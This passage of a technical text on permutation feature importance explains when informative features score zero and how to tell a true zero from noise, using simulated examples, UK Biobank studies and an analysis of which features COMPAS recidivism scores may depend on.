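This version's scores varied much less than plain permutation's across the 100 neural networks with two nearly equal inputs. The standard deviation between networks was 12% of the mean score for x₁ and 10% for x₂, compared with 27% and 36% for plain permutation. The average scores were also close to the true values. Zhu and Apley left conditional permutation out of this comparison because they had already rejected it on theoretical grounds.

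Results depend on how the local differences are combined. Borgonovo and colleagues combined them into two indices of their own and tested both on the ten-feature equation with correlated features. One index, which depends on the width of the intervals, gave values and a ranking far from the truth. The other gave x₁ and x₂ the same rank as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if the features were uncorrelated.

With accumulated local effects, a zero means that the model's predictions don't change with the feature near the data. If a model uses only one of two identical features, the other scores zero even though it determines the target. The method also still gives X₁ a false importance of 1 in the X₁ − X₂ model, because changing one of two identical features even slightly produces points outside the data.

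## Data built with known answers: informative features that score exactly zero

An informative feature can score exactly zero even when no other feature overlaps with it. The loss may be insensitive to the kind of information the feature carries, or the model may not have learned to use that information. The predictions may also depend on the feature without becoming more accurate as a result, or the score may be too coarse to show a change. Simulated data help to separate these causes because whoever writes the equation knows what each feature reveals about the target.

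### A loss that ignores how widely outcomes vary

Some features carry information about the target's spread but not its mean. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal features, and let Y follow a normal distribution with mean X₂ and variance exp(X₁). About 95% of outcomes lie within 0.7 of X₂ when X₁ is −2, and within 5.3 when X₁ is 2.

Predicting the conditional mean minimizes expected squared loss, so the best model predicts X₂ and ignores X₁. Shuffling X₁ doesn't change the model's predictions, so its importance is exactly 0. Conditional permutation, a leave-one-out refit and a single-feature refit also give X₁ an importance of 0 under squared loss.

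Log loss gives a different answer because it rewards predicting the whole distribution. If a model predicts a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, its log loss is ½ ln(2πv) + (Y − m)²/(2v). With the correct mean and variance, the second term averages ½. After the shuffle, the model divides by exp(X₁′) instead of exp(X₁), so this term averages

½ · E[exp(X₁)] · E[exp(−X₁′)] = ½ · √e · √e = e/2

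Shuffling doesn't change the average of the first term, because it only moves the predicted variances to other rows. The importance of X₁ is therefore (e − 1)/2, or about 0.86 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Wrong values of X₁ again raise the loss more than leaving X₁ out, since a model without X₁ that predicts a normal distribution with the same variance in every row would have a loss only 0.25 nats higher than the original model's.

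Ewald and colleagues use a similar example to show that a zero doesn't imply independence, even when the model is the best possible under squared loss. (Their version uses X₁ itself as the variance, which would sometimes make the variance negative. The exponential avoids this.) Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions. They assume that the noise is independent of the features, which is standard in regression, and also argue that models can generally capture only averages. But that assumption excludes problems in which the spread matters most, such as estimating the risk of an extreme loss.

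An analyst who has only a squared-loss model can train a second model to predict the first one's squared errors. In the example, the average squared error at a given X₁ is exp(X₁), so the second model would rely on X₁. The problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no target coded 1 and 0, because its mean is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution.

### A relation that the model never learned

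The straight line fitted to Y = X² gave X a score of zero because it missed the relation, but its poor predictions were a warning. A model can also miss a relation and still predict perfectly. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give an example in which X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, X₂ is the square of X₁, and the target equals X₂. A linear model trained on both features predicts perfectly using only X₂, so shuffling X₁ doesn't change its predictions and X₁ scores 0. A linear model trained on X₁ alone does no better than a constant, so the single-feature refit also gives 0. Yet X₁ completely determines the target, and any model that can fit the curve could predict the target from X₁ alone.

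Flexible models can miss relations too. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, some features affected the target only in pairs, either through the product of two values or through whether their signs matched. They retrained boosted trees on 70% of a 500-row data set, leaving out one feature at a time. The trees hadn't learned the interactions, so the leave-one-out scores didn't identify these features, although each was essential to the target. The same trends appeared with 5,000 rows.

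### Predictions that respond to a feature for no benefit

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a zero that the model ignores a feature. Suppose that Y = bX + noise, that X has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model predicts cX. Before the shuffle, the squared loss is (b − c)² plus the variance of the noise. Afterwards it is b² + c² plus the same variance, so

importance of X = 2bc

If X has no relation to the target, b is 0 and so is the importance, however large c is. With c = 3, the predictions vary widely with X, but they are no worse with a random value of X than with the true one. The importance is also 0 for any model and any loss when a feature is independent of the target and the other features taken together, because shuffling it doesn't change the distribution of the table.

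Comparing the predictions before and after the shuffle does detect this reliance. The average squared difference between them is 2c², or 18 when c is 3. With independent features, half of that average is the total index of the model's predictions, one of the measures that Borgonovo and colleagues discuss. An analyst can compute this index without target values. But the index is the same whether b is 3 or 0, so it can't show whether the reliance helps.

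A feature can also score zero when the model's use of it helps some predictions and harms others by the same total amount. Suppose Y = X in two equally large groups, and the model predicts X in one group and −X in the other. The formula gives an importance of 2 in the first group and −2 in the second, so the overall importance is 0, even though X determines the target and the model uses it in every prediction. Scoring each group separately would reveal both facts.

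### Accuracy changes only when a decision flips

Even the best possible model can give an informative feature an importance of zero if importance is measured by the drop in accuracy. Let the feature be a fair coin flip, and let the target be 1 with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.6 after tails. The more likely class is 1 either way, so the best model always predicts 1 and is right 75% of the time, both before and after the shuffle. Refitting the model without the feature also gives an importance of zero, because the new model still predicts 1 every time.

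Shuffling the feature does change scores that use the predicted probabilities. Log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.63 nats, and the area under the ROC curve falls from 0.70 to 0.50. This area is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half.

This example is also an exception to a claim by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who list accuracy among the measures for which a leave-one-out score of zero means that a feature adds no information beyond the other features. Here the score is zero, although the feature changes the probability of the outcome.

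### Five features and two accurate models

Ewald and colleagues compared several importance measures on 10,000 simulated rows. X₁, X₃ and X₅ are independent standard normal features. X₂ is X₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and X₄ is X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target is

Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄·X₅ + noise

where the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.1. The next table shows what a model that had learned this equation perfectly would score under squared loss. As before, "alone" means a single-feature refit and "without" a leave-one-out refit.

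| Feature | Alone | Without | Plain permutation | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₄ | 1.01 | 0.02 | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| X₅ | 1.00 | 2.01 | 4.02 | 4.02 |

They trained two models on 70% of the rows: a linear model that included the products of all pairs of features, and a random forest. On the remaining rows, R² was 0.997 for the linear model and 0.994 for the forest, both close to the maximum possible given the noise.

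Single-feature refits correctly identified X₃, X₄ and X₅ as carrying marginal information. Permutation importance detected X₄ and X₅ but missed X₃, which alone explains a third of the target's variance. Ewald and colleagues suggest that the models rely mainly on X₄, which contains nearly all the information X₃ carries about the target.

In the linear model, X₁ and X₂ also scored as important, although they are unrelated to the target. The fitted equation contained the terms 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, which almost cancel on real rows and typically change a prediction by less than 0.001. Shuffling X₁ breaks this cancellation and raises the loss by about 0.26. The mechanism is the same as in the X₁ − X₂ example, but here it arose in ordinary training.

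The weight of 0.36 was due to sampling noise. With 7,000 training rows and two features this similar, the weight has a standard error of roughly 1.2. Another sample could easily have given a weight of 1.2, which would have raised the score of X₁ to about 2.9, not far below that of X₄. An analyst who read the linear model's scores as measures of marginal information would keep X₁ and discard X₃.

Conditional permutation and leave-one-out refits both picked out X₅. Ewald and colleagues count this as correct because they hold that only X₅ adds information to the other features. But X₄ adds some too, since its own noise affects the target and no other feature contains that noise. Removing X₄ raises the lowest achievable loss by 0.02, which triples the best model's error from 0.01, the noise variance, to 0.03. This rise is only 1% of the rise for X₅, so it would hardly show on a chart scaled to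 the largest score.

The experiment also imitated a single-feature refit without training a new model, by averaging the original model's predictions over random values of all the features except one. For X₁ in the linear model, the average retains the term 0.36X₁, which predicts worse than a constant, so X₁ and X₂ received negative scores. Averaging over values that are plausible given X₁ avoids this, because the two terms cancel again. The results of this version agreed with the refits, but it requires a model of how all the other features depend on X₁.

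### When a score implies independence

Ewald and colleagues used proofs and counterexamples to work out what each measure implies about the data. Their results apply to expected scores, without the noise of a finite sample. In the table, "best" means the lowest achievable loss of the kind named.

| Measure | Not zero means | Zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Marginal information, if the feature is independent of the others given the target | No marginal information, if the model is best under log loss and the feature is independent of the others both overall and given the target |
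| Single-feature refit | Marginal information, if the models are best under squared or log loss | No marginal information, if the models are best under log loss |
| Conditional permutation | Conditional information, for any model | No conditional information, if the model is best under log loss |
| Leave-one-out refit | Conditional information, if the models are best under squared or log loss | No conditional information, if the models are best under log loss |

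Every entry in the last column requires the best possible model under log loss. This requirement excludes models that have failed to learn a relation and losses that ignore the spread of outcomes. Ewald and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can be certain of having such a model.

The single-feature refit has a clear advantage over permutation importance as a test for marginal information because it requires no assumption about how the features relate to one another. With the best models under log loss, its result equals the *mutual information* between the feature and the target, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the coin-flip example, it is 0.06 nats. Ewald and colleagues add that a direct statistical test of independence may suit this question even better, since the question involves only two variables.

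### Why permutation importance rarely meets the conditions

The two independence conditions for permutation importance are hard to satisfy together. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. Two biomarkers are each high in 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones, and they are independent within each group. They are high together in 34% of all patients, compared with 25% if they were independent overall. Because both are related to the disease, they are also related to each other across all patients.

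The same argument works for any yes-or-no target. Let A be any statement about the feature, such as "the biomarker is high", and let B be any statement about the other features. Write p for the share of positive cases, a₁ and a₀ for the probability of A among positive and negative cases, and b₁ and b₀ for the same probabilities of B. If the feature is independent of the others given the target, then

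P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B) = p(1 − p) · (a₁ − a₀) · (b₁ − b₀)

If the feature is also independent of the others overall, the right-hand side has to be 0 for every choice of A and B. This happens only if the feature has the same distribution in both classes, or if all the other features together do. In the first case, the feature carries no marginal information, so the conditions already assume the conclusion that the zero was meant to support. In the second case, the other features carry no information about the target, and the full model is in effect a refit on this feature alone.

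Geiger and Heckerman (1993), in *Dependence and Relevance*, proved a more general theorem that gives the same result for joint normal distributions and also covers sets of binary variables in which every combination of values can occur. A similar rule for single variables appears in *Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (2017). If two variables are independent both before and after a third is known, at least one of them is independent of the third. The rule holds for normal and binary data, and whenever a graph of connections between variables represents exactly the independences in the data.

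Geiger and Heckerman also give an exception, in which the target records the results of two fair coin tosses and so has four possible values. The tosses are independent, and they stay independent once the target is known because it fixes both results. Each toss also carries information about the target. The example meets the conditions, and permutation importance is correctly above zero, but few real targets reveal the exact value of every input.

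### Does a zero concern marginal or conditional information?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that permutation importance is suited to more than marginal information, because training filters out features that add nothing to the others. The best possible model doesn't depend on such a feature, so shuffling it doesn't raise the loss. If a feature does add something and the noise is independent of the features, the best predictions depend on it, and shuffling it raises the loss.

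They prove that for the best model, under both plain and conditional permutation, an importance of zero means exactly that the feature has no conditional information. The proof requires a strictly convex loss, such as squared loss, and assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others. They also show that the conditions set by Ewald and colleagues imply the absence of conditional information.

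The five-feature experiment fits this reading, since X₃ carries marginal information but adds none beyond what X₄ provides, and it scores zero. An experiment in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) also supports it. The target was the square of X₁ plus noise, and a second feature, X₂, had no effect of its own. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. In each of 100 repetitions, a range of standard models was trained on 800 rows and scored on 200.

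X₂ scored close to zero in all the models except linear regression and the lasso, which can't represent the curve. Of the remaining models, only support vector regression and k-nearest neighbours relied on X₂ slightly when the correlation was very high. With a correlation of 0.9, a model trained on X₂ alone could explain about two thirds of the variance in X₁². The near-zero scores therefore don't measure how much information X₂ carries on its own.

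The proof applies to the best possible model, which trained models only approximate. Hooker and colleagues found that forests can give a clearly positive score to a correlated feature with no effect, so the filter doesn't always work. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* found that the scores of X₂ shrank as the sample grew, but still recommends conditional replacement over plain shuffling for finite samples. A trained model can also miss a feature that adds information, so a zero from it is weaker evidence than a zero from the best possible model.

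### Five meanings of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues use *null importance* to mean a precise definition of an irrelevant feature, and they distinguish five main versions.

| Kind of irrelevance | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional | The model's prediction never changes with the feature |
| Marginal | The feature and the target are independent |
| Conditional | The feature and the target are independent once all the other features are known |
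| Risk-based | The lowest loss that a given kind of model can achieve is the same without the feature |
| Causal | Setting the feature to different values doesn't change the distribution of the target |

Functional irrelevance also has local versions, which require only that the prediction doesn't change near a particular input. The framework also covers fairness criteria, each of which requires a protected attribute to be irrelevant in some sense.

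Conditional and risk-based irrelevance are the same if the loss rewards predicting the whole distribution and the models are flexible enough to do so. Marginal and causal irrelevance are the same if an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random. Without such conditions, the definitions of irrelevance can differ. For example, if X affects the target only through M, changing X changes the target, but X adds no information once M is known.

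Permutation importance doesn't match any of the five exactly. A functionally irrelevant feature always scores zero, but a feature can also score zero when the model uses it, as X does in the model that predicts 3X for an unrelated target.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data to compare importance measures. Each had six features with a designed role and twelve that were pure noise. They computed permutation importance from the true equation for the target's mean instead of from a trained model, so none of the zeros can be due to a model failing to learn. The table shows the scores that seven of these equations imply under squared loss.

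| How the data work | Features | Permutation importance | Marginal information | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | All six | 36 | yes | yes |
| Matching signs in pairs | All six | 18 | no | yes |
| Signals with noisy copies | Signals | 18 | yes | yes |
| | Noisy copies | 0 | yes | no |
| Chains of three, where only the last affects the target directly | Last in chain | at least 9 | yes | yes |
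| | Earlier in chain | 0 | yes | no |
| Averages of two near-copies | Both copies | about 4.5 | yes | very little |
| Curved signals with squared, noisy copies | Signals | 1.6 | yes | yes |
| | Squared copies | 0 | yes | no |
| Separate features for mean and spread | Mean features | 18 | yes | yes |
| | Spread features | 0 | yes | yes |

All the features that score zero in this table carry marginal information. The spread features also add information that no other feature contains, but they don't appear in an equation for the mean. The earlier features in each chain affect the target causally, so someone could change the outcome by changing them. If that person relied on the permutation score of zero, they would wrongly conclude that these features don't matter.

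The near-copies, by contrast, had permutation scores well above zero because the equation uses both, although either could almost replace the other. Their scores from leave-one-out refits were so low that they were hard to tell from those of the twelve noise features.

Other importance measures can produce misleading zeros too. Raskutti and colleagues also tested MinShap, which one of them helped develop. It scores a feature by the smallest improvement from adding that feature to any subset of the others. In the simulations, every feature that acted only in pairs scored zero, because adding it without its partner brought no improvement.

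Raskutti and colleagues then applied MinShap to 300 molecular measurements from 461 breast tumours of two types. A random forest that used these measurements to tell the types apart had an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 on held-out tumours, where 0.5 would be chance. MinShap gave all 300 measurements a score of zero. They attribute this to overlap among the measurements, half of which had a correlation of at least 0.72 with another measurement.

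## A medical prediction study: telling a true zero from noise

Analysts can only estimate a feature's expected score from a limited number of cases, so an irrelevant feature may score a little above zero and a useful one a little below. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) develops a test to distinguish irrelevant features from useful ones and applies it to data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

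Such a test starts from a *null hypothesis*, for example that a feature adds nothing to the others. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. A score is significant if its p-value is below a threshold, usually 5%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of irrelevant features that get significant scores, and *power* is the share of relevant features that do. A score that isn't significant is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the true value may still be above zero.

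### Three sources of variation

An importance score would change with another random shuffle, other test cases, or another training run. More shuffles reduce only the variation from shuffling.

Suppose that an analyst tests a classifier on 200 patients. A fifth of them are borderline, which means that a random value of the feature flips the model's decision half the time. The other decisions never change. Each shuffle then changes about 20 answers, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right, and the drop in accuracy is the difference between the two. If the patients are independent and the drop is small, the standard error with n patients and B shuffles is about

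√[(0.05 + 0.05/B) / n]

The first 0.05 comes from which patients are in the test set, and the second comes from the shuffling. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 2.5 standard errors.

| Test patients | Shuffles | Standard error (percentage points) | Drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
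| 2,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

With 200 patients, a drop of 2 points cannot be detected reliably, however many shuffles are run. An analyst who calculated the standard error only from the spread between 1,000 shuffles would get 0.05 points, which is about 30 times too small.

These figures all describe one trained model. Another training run might produce a model that uses the feature more or less, just as scores for one input differed severalfold among the 100 similarly accurate neural networks. An analyst can measure this variation by retraining the model on several random splits of the data. But the splits share patients, so their scores aren't independent and the usual formula understates the variance.

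*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes Nadeau and Bengio's correction to the standard error. The usual formula divides the variance between k scores by k, while the correction multiplies it by 1/k + (test cases / training cases). With ten splits of 1,000 patients into 800 for training and 200 for testing, the factor is 0.35 instead of 0.1, which makes the standard error almost 1.9 times as large. With unlimited splits, the corrected standard error would still be half the standard deviation between the scores, because resplitting adds no new patients. As *xplainfi* notes, the correction needs scores from several training runs, so it can't be used for a single model.

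### More test data can make a false positive more certain

Chamma and colleagues show that plain shuffling can give an irrelevant feature a positive score that doesn't disappear as the test set grows. Mi and colleagues, who developed a test based on plain shuffling, had argued that such a score would disappear.

The proof uses a linear model and squared loss. The feature's true coefficient is 0, but its fitted coefficient ŵ is slightly off because the training data are limited. Shuffling therefore changes each prediction by ŵ times the difference between the old and new values. In the resulting change in loss, the terms that involve the target's noise or the shuffled values average out over a large test set. The remaining term is

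2ŵ · Cov(feature, error from the other coefficients)

This is generally not zero if the feature correlates with others whose coefficients are also slightly off. Only more training data would shrink it.

For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The target is X₁ plus noise with variance 1, X₂ is irrelevant, and training produces the model 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂. As the test set grows, the score of X₂ approaches 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018. With one shuffle and 200 test cases, the standard error is about 0.02, so this score is not significant. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.003, and the same score is more than six standard errors above zero.

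The positive score correctly shows that this model relies on X₂. It is a false positive only if it is taken as evidence that X₂ adds information beyond X₁. With conditional permutation, the expected score of X₂ in the same model is exactly 0.

### The conditional test

The test by Chamma and colleagues combines conditional permutation with a standard error:

1. Train the predictive model, in their case usually a deep neural network.
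2. On the test cases, generate plausible replacement values by shuffling residuals, with a random forest as the model of the feature.
3. For each test case, subtract the loss with the true value from the loss with the replacement. Repeat this for several shuffles and average the results.
4. Average these differences over all test cases to get the score, and use their spread between cases to estimate its standard error.
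5. Divide the score by its standard error. For an irrelevant feature, the ratio should follow a standard normal distribution, so a ratio above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

(The published algorithm divides by the standard deviation between cases, without the factor of √n that turns it into a standard error. The ratio can have a standard normal distribution only with that factor.)

This standard error covers the shuffling and the test set, but not retraining. Chamma and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with enough training and test data, the test is valid beyond the one trained model, provided the model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of training cases n grows. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who include two of the test's three developers, consider this condition unrealistic for highly flexible models (*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, 2026). They note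 that a neural network's error typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With 50 features, a thousand times more data would reduce the error by less than 13%, compared with 82% at the required rate. The data may have a simpler structure that speeds up learning, but Paillard and colleagues doubt that this would be enough.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* points out that when a model makes almost no use of an irrelevant feature, replacing the feature's values barely changes the predictions. The score and its estimated standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. The paper therefore proposes a corrected variance. It also proves that an irrelevant feature's conditional score approaches zero if either the model or the replacement values become accurate. A leave-one-out refit, by contrast,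 depends on two separately trained models, whose errors may not cancel.

### False positives and power in simulation

In their first simulation, Chamma and colleagues generated 300 cases with 100 features in ten correlated blocks. Five features, each from a different block, determined the target through a linear term, a curve and a product. They compared their conditional test with one that used plain shuffling and the same kind of network, running each 100 times at every correlation level from 0 to 0.8. The conditional test kept its false-positive rate at the intended 5%, while the rate for plain shuffling rose above 5% as correlation increased. The two tests had almost the same power and ranked the features about equally well.

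Even a 5% false-positive rate gives nearly five false positives per run when 95 features are irrelevant, almost as many as there are relevant features. Ewald and colleagues recommend controlling the error rate across all the features tested. One simple method divides the 5% threshold by the number of features, but this reduces the test's power. In the example with 200 patients and ten shuffles, correcting for 100 features would raise the smallest reliably detectable drop from 4.1 to 6.9 percentage points.

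Another benchmark had 1,000 cases, 50 features, correlations of 0.8 and five kinds of target. The conditional test again kept false positives to 5%, whether its predictive model was a neural network or a random forest. Its power was high with the network but poor with the forest, which predicted less well when features interacted. A non-significant result from the forest was therefore much weaker evidence that a feature was irrelevant than one from the network. Leave-one-out refits also controlled false positives but had low power.

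Tests of one feature at a time had too many false positives by this standard. But these tests measure marginal information, which a feature that correlates at 0.8 with a relevant one often carries, so many of the false positives were correct detections of marginal information.

### What the test selected in the UK Biobank

Chamma and colleagues used brain-imaging and social variables to predict the volunteers' age, cognition, mood and habits such as smoking. The two tests mostly agreed. They differed most for age, where plain shuffling flagged 66 brain measurements and the conditional test did not flag 16 of them. Chamma and colleagues attribute these 16 extra findings to correlations between brain variables, which they say lead to spurious findings.

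Their own check with a known answer makes this less certain. They kept the 671 real Biobank inputs and generated an artificial outcome from a random selection of them. The conditional test had more power, but both tests kept false positives at the intended rate because most of the inputs were only weakly correlated. Plain shuffling therefore doesn't produce excess false positives across these data as a whole, though it might among the more strongly correlated brain measurements. Some of the 16 may be redundant with other measurements, and others may have effects that the conditional test missed. Chamma and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are hard to judge because nobody knows the true answer for the real outcome.

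### Shuffling the target instead

An older test shuffles the target instead of the feature. Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Permutation importance* to correct the bias of random forests towards features with many categories. The analyst shuffles the target across cases, trains a new model and computes every feature's importance. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of scores each feature gets when the features have no real relationship with the target. A feature's p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a score at least as high as the one it got with the unshuffled target.

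With 100 shuffles, simple counting can't give a p-value below about 1%. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* explains that Altmann and colleagues fit a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the scores, which allows smaller p-values with fewer retrainings. In their simulations, uninformative features did not get significant p-values.

Shuffling the target preserves the correlations between features but removes every feature's relation to the target. A feature that merely correlates with a useful one can therefore be significant, because the original model may use it as a substitute.

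| Test | What the analyst shuffles | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffling with one model | The feature | On average, this model predicts no worse with random values of the feature |
| Chamma and colleagues | The part of the feature that the others can't predict | The feature adds no information to the others |
| Altmann and colleagues | The target, followed by retraining | No feature is related to the target |

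### Averaging models before computing importance

A more accurate model can make importance scores more reliable, and averaging the predictions of several models often improves accuracy. Paillard and colleagues tested whether it is better to score the averaged model or to score each model separately and average the scores. Scoring the averaged model gave clearly better results for leave-one-out refits, but made almost no difference for permutation importance.

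For example, suppose Y is X plus noise, X has variance 1, and two trained models predict 0.5X and 1.5X. The true refit importance is 1. Each model alone gives an estimate of 0.75, because its own errors reduce the apparent benefit of X. The averaged model predicts X and gives the correct value of 1. The two models' permutation importances are 1 and 3, which average to 2, and the averaged model's permutation importance is also 2.

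This holds more generally under squared loss, provided that replacing a feature's values leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. The average squared prediction is then the same before and after the replacement, so it cancels out and the importance is 2·E[Y·(f(X) − f(X̃))], where X̃ contains the replacement values. This expression is linear in f, so averaging models and averaging scores give the same expected result. The condition holds for conditional permutation with accurate replacements, and for plain shuffling when features are independent.

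For refits under squared loss, Paillard and colleagues derive that averaging B models multiplies the error caused by imperfect training by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this error falls by 45%. The formula assumes that training errors come from variation between models and not from a bias that differs between the full and reduced models. It also leaves out the error from a finite test set.

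In simulations with 512 cases and 20 features, averaging models improved the accuracy of refit scores and the separation of relevant from irrelevant features. For permutation importance, the gains were "barely visible", although the averaged model predicted much better than the individual models.

Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. From 2,922 proteins, they kept the 50 with the strongest individual associations and trained ten boosted-tree models. The averaged model had an R² of 0.62, compared with a mean of 0.54 for the individual models. Using its refit scores, they identified two proteins related to insulin and fat mass, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2. When they averaged the individual models' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. The gain from averaging the models may be smaller elsewhere,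 because they deliberately varied the models' settings and some of the ten were probably poor.

### What counts as evidence of absence

A non-significant score may mean only that the study was too small. Suppose shuffling a feature lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point on 200 patients, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to 4.3 points. The data are consistent with both no effect and a 4-point drop, which could matter a great deal in a medical test.

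To show that any effect is negligible, the analyst has to decide how large a drop would matter, then check that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 1 point, a one-sided 95% interval needs a standard error below about 0.6 points, even when the measured drop is exactly 0. In the example with borderline patients and ten shuffles, this requires about 1,500 test patients, or about 3,400 for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible when the true drop is 0. Fewer patients are needed if shuffling changes fewer decisions.

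If a model doesn't use the feature, every difference is zero and the interval has no width. But a small test set can give the same result when the model does use the feature. If the feature affects the predictions for only 3% of patients, a test set of 20 will include none of them more than half the time. Even if this model doesn't use the feature, another training run might produce one that does, so a claim about the training method needs an interval that includes variation between runs. A narrow interval still can't rule out information that the chosen loss or type of model would miss even with unlimited data.

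Analysts can use a planted feature to check whether the whole procedure could have found an effect. They add to real data an effect of the smallest size that matters, retrain the model, run the same test, and repeat this many times. If the test detects the planted effect in 90 of 100 runs, it would probably have detected a real one of the same kind and size. If it detects the effect in only 30, a non-significant result for the real feature is weak evidence that the feature has no such effect.

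The planted effect has to resemble the one the analyst wants to rule out. To test for conditional information, it should come from the part of the feature that the other features can't predict. It should also have the same form as the effect in question. In the benchmark by Chamma and colleagues, the distilled conditional randomization test worked well only when features didn't interact, so it could detect a planted linear effect and still miss an interaction.

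Paillard and colleagues tested their method on data for 50 genes from 572 breast cancer patients. They left ten known driver genes intact and shuffled the other 40 across patients to make them irrelevant. The driver genes came earlier in the ranking from the averaged model than in the ranking from the averaged individual scores. But shuffling also removed the correlations between the driver genes and the other 40, so this test was easier than finding the driver genes among correlated ones.

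## Recidivism scores: a zero in one model and not in its equally good rivals

Even when a test shows convincingly that one model doesn't use a feature, another model that predicts just as well may rely on it heavily. Fisher and colleagues therefore measure a feature's importance across a set of good models. They used this approach to estimate how much the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, might depend on race and sex.

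They start from model reliance, the ratio form of permutation importance, in which 1 means no reliance. *Model class reliance* is the lowest and highest model reliance among all the good models of a certain kind:

1. Choose a class of models, such as all linear models with limited coefficients.
2. Choose a reference model and a margin, such as 10% of its loss.
3. Keep every model in the class whose loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than the margin.
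4. Find the lowest and the highest reliance on the feature among these models.

The models kept in step 3 form a *Rashomon set*. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

If the highest reliance is close to 1, no good model in the class depends much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it. If the range is wide and starts at 1, a zero from one model applies only to that model, and another analyst could have trained an equally good model in which the feature has a high score.

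The range doesn't depend on the training algorithm, because it covers every model in the class, including those no algorithm would select. Covering every model also makes the range hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues developed a search method for linear models and some non-linear ones, but they describe the problem as unsolved for neural networks.

### Two nearly redundant features

When two features are exact copies, a model can put all its weight on either one without any change in loss, as with the ten copies earlier. When they differ slightly, the margin matters. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and that the target is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ plus noise with variance 1. For a linear model aX₁ + bX₂, the formula of Fisher and colleagues gives

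reliance on X₁ = 1 + 2a · [Cov(Y, X₁) − b · Cov(X₁, X₂)] / loss

In this example, the two covariances are 0.95 and 0.9.

| Model | Loss | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| X₁ only | 1.05 | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| X₂ only | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 1.2X₁ − 0.2X₂ | 1.10 | 3.47 | 1.05 |

With a margin of 10%, all four models count as good, and reliance on X₁ ranges from 1 to 3.49. (A few models fall slightly below 1, but Fisher and colleagues cut their ranges off at 1.) With a margin of 1%, the range is only 1.16 to 2.00, so no linear model within that margin can ignore X₁.

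The range also depends on the class of models. When a feature has an exact copy, a model can give the two large weights that cancel out, which can raise the feature's reliance without limit, as in the earlier examples of extrapolation. The range therefore has a finite upper end only if the class limits the weights. Borgonovo and colleagues, including Rudin, who helped develop model class reliance, now consider unrestricted shuffling flawed because it makes models extrapolate.

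Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of permutation importance. With the 10% margin, it would range only from 1 to 1.21 for X₁. Good linear models can rely heavily on X₁, but X₁ adds little to any of them beyond what X₂ also provides.

### What the COMPAS scores could depend on

COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders can see its scores but not its formula. Fisher and colleagues analysed public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, listed as African-American or Caucasian. Their models predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent recidivism, not whether the defendant reoffended, and so approximate COMPAS itself.

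They divided the features into two groups and shuffled the features in each group together. The "admissible" group contained age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. The "inadmissible" group contained race and sex, so the analysis gives no separate result for race.

Each model in their class compares a defendant with 500 others and adds up the weighted similarities. The models can therefore fit curves and interactions, and a cap on the weights keeps them fairly smooth. Fisher and colleagues used those 500 defendants to set up the class, train the reference model and set the margin at 10% of the cross-validated loss. They used the remaining 2,873 to measure reliance.

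| Features shuffled | Reference model | Range among good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

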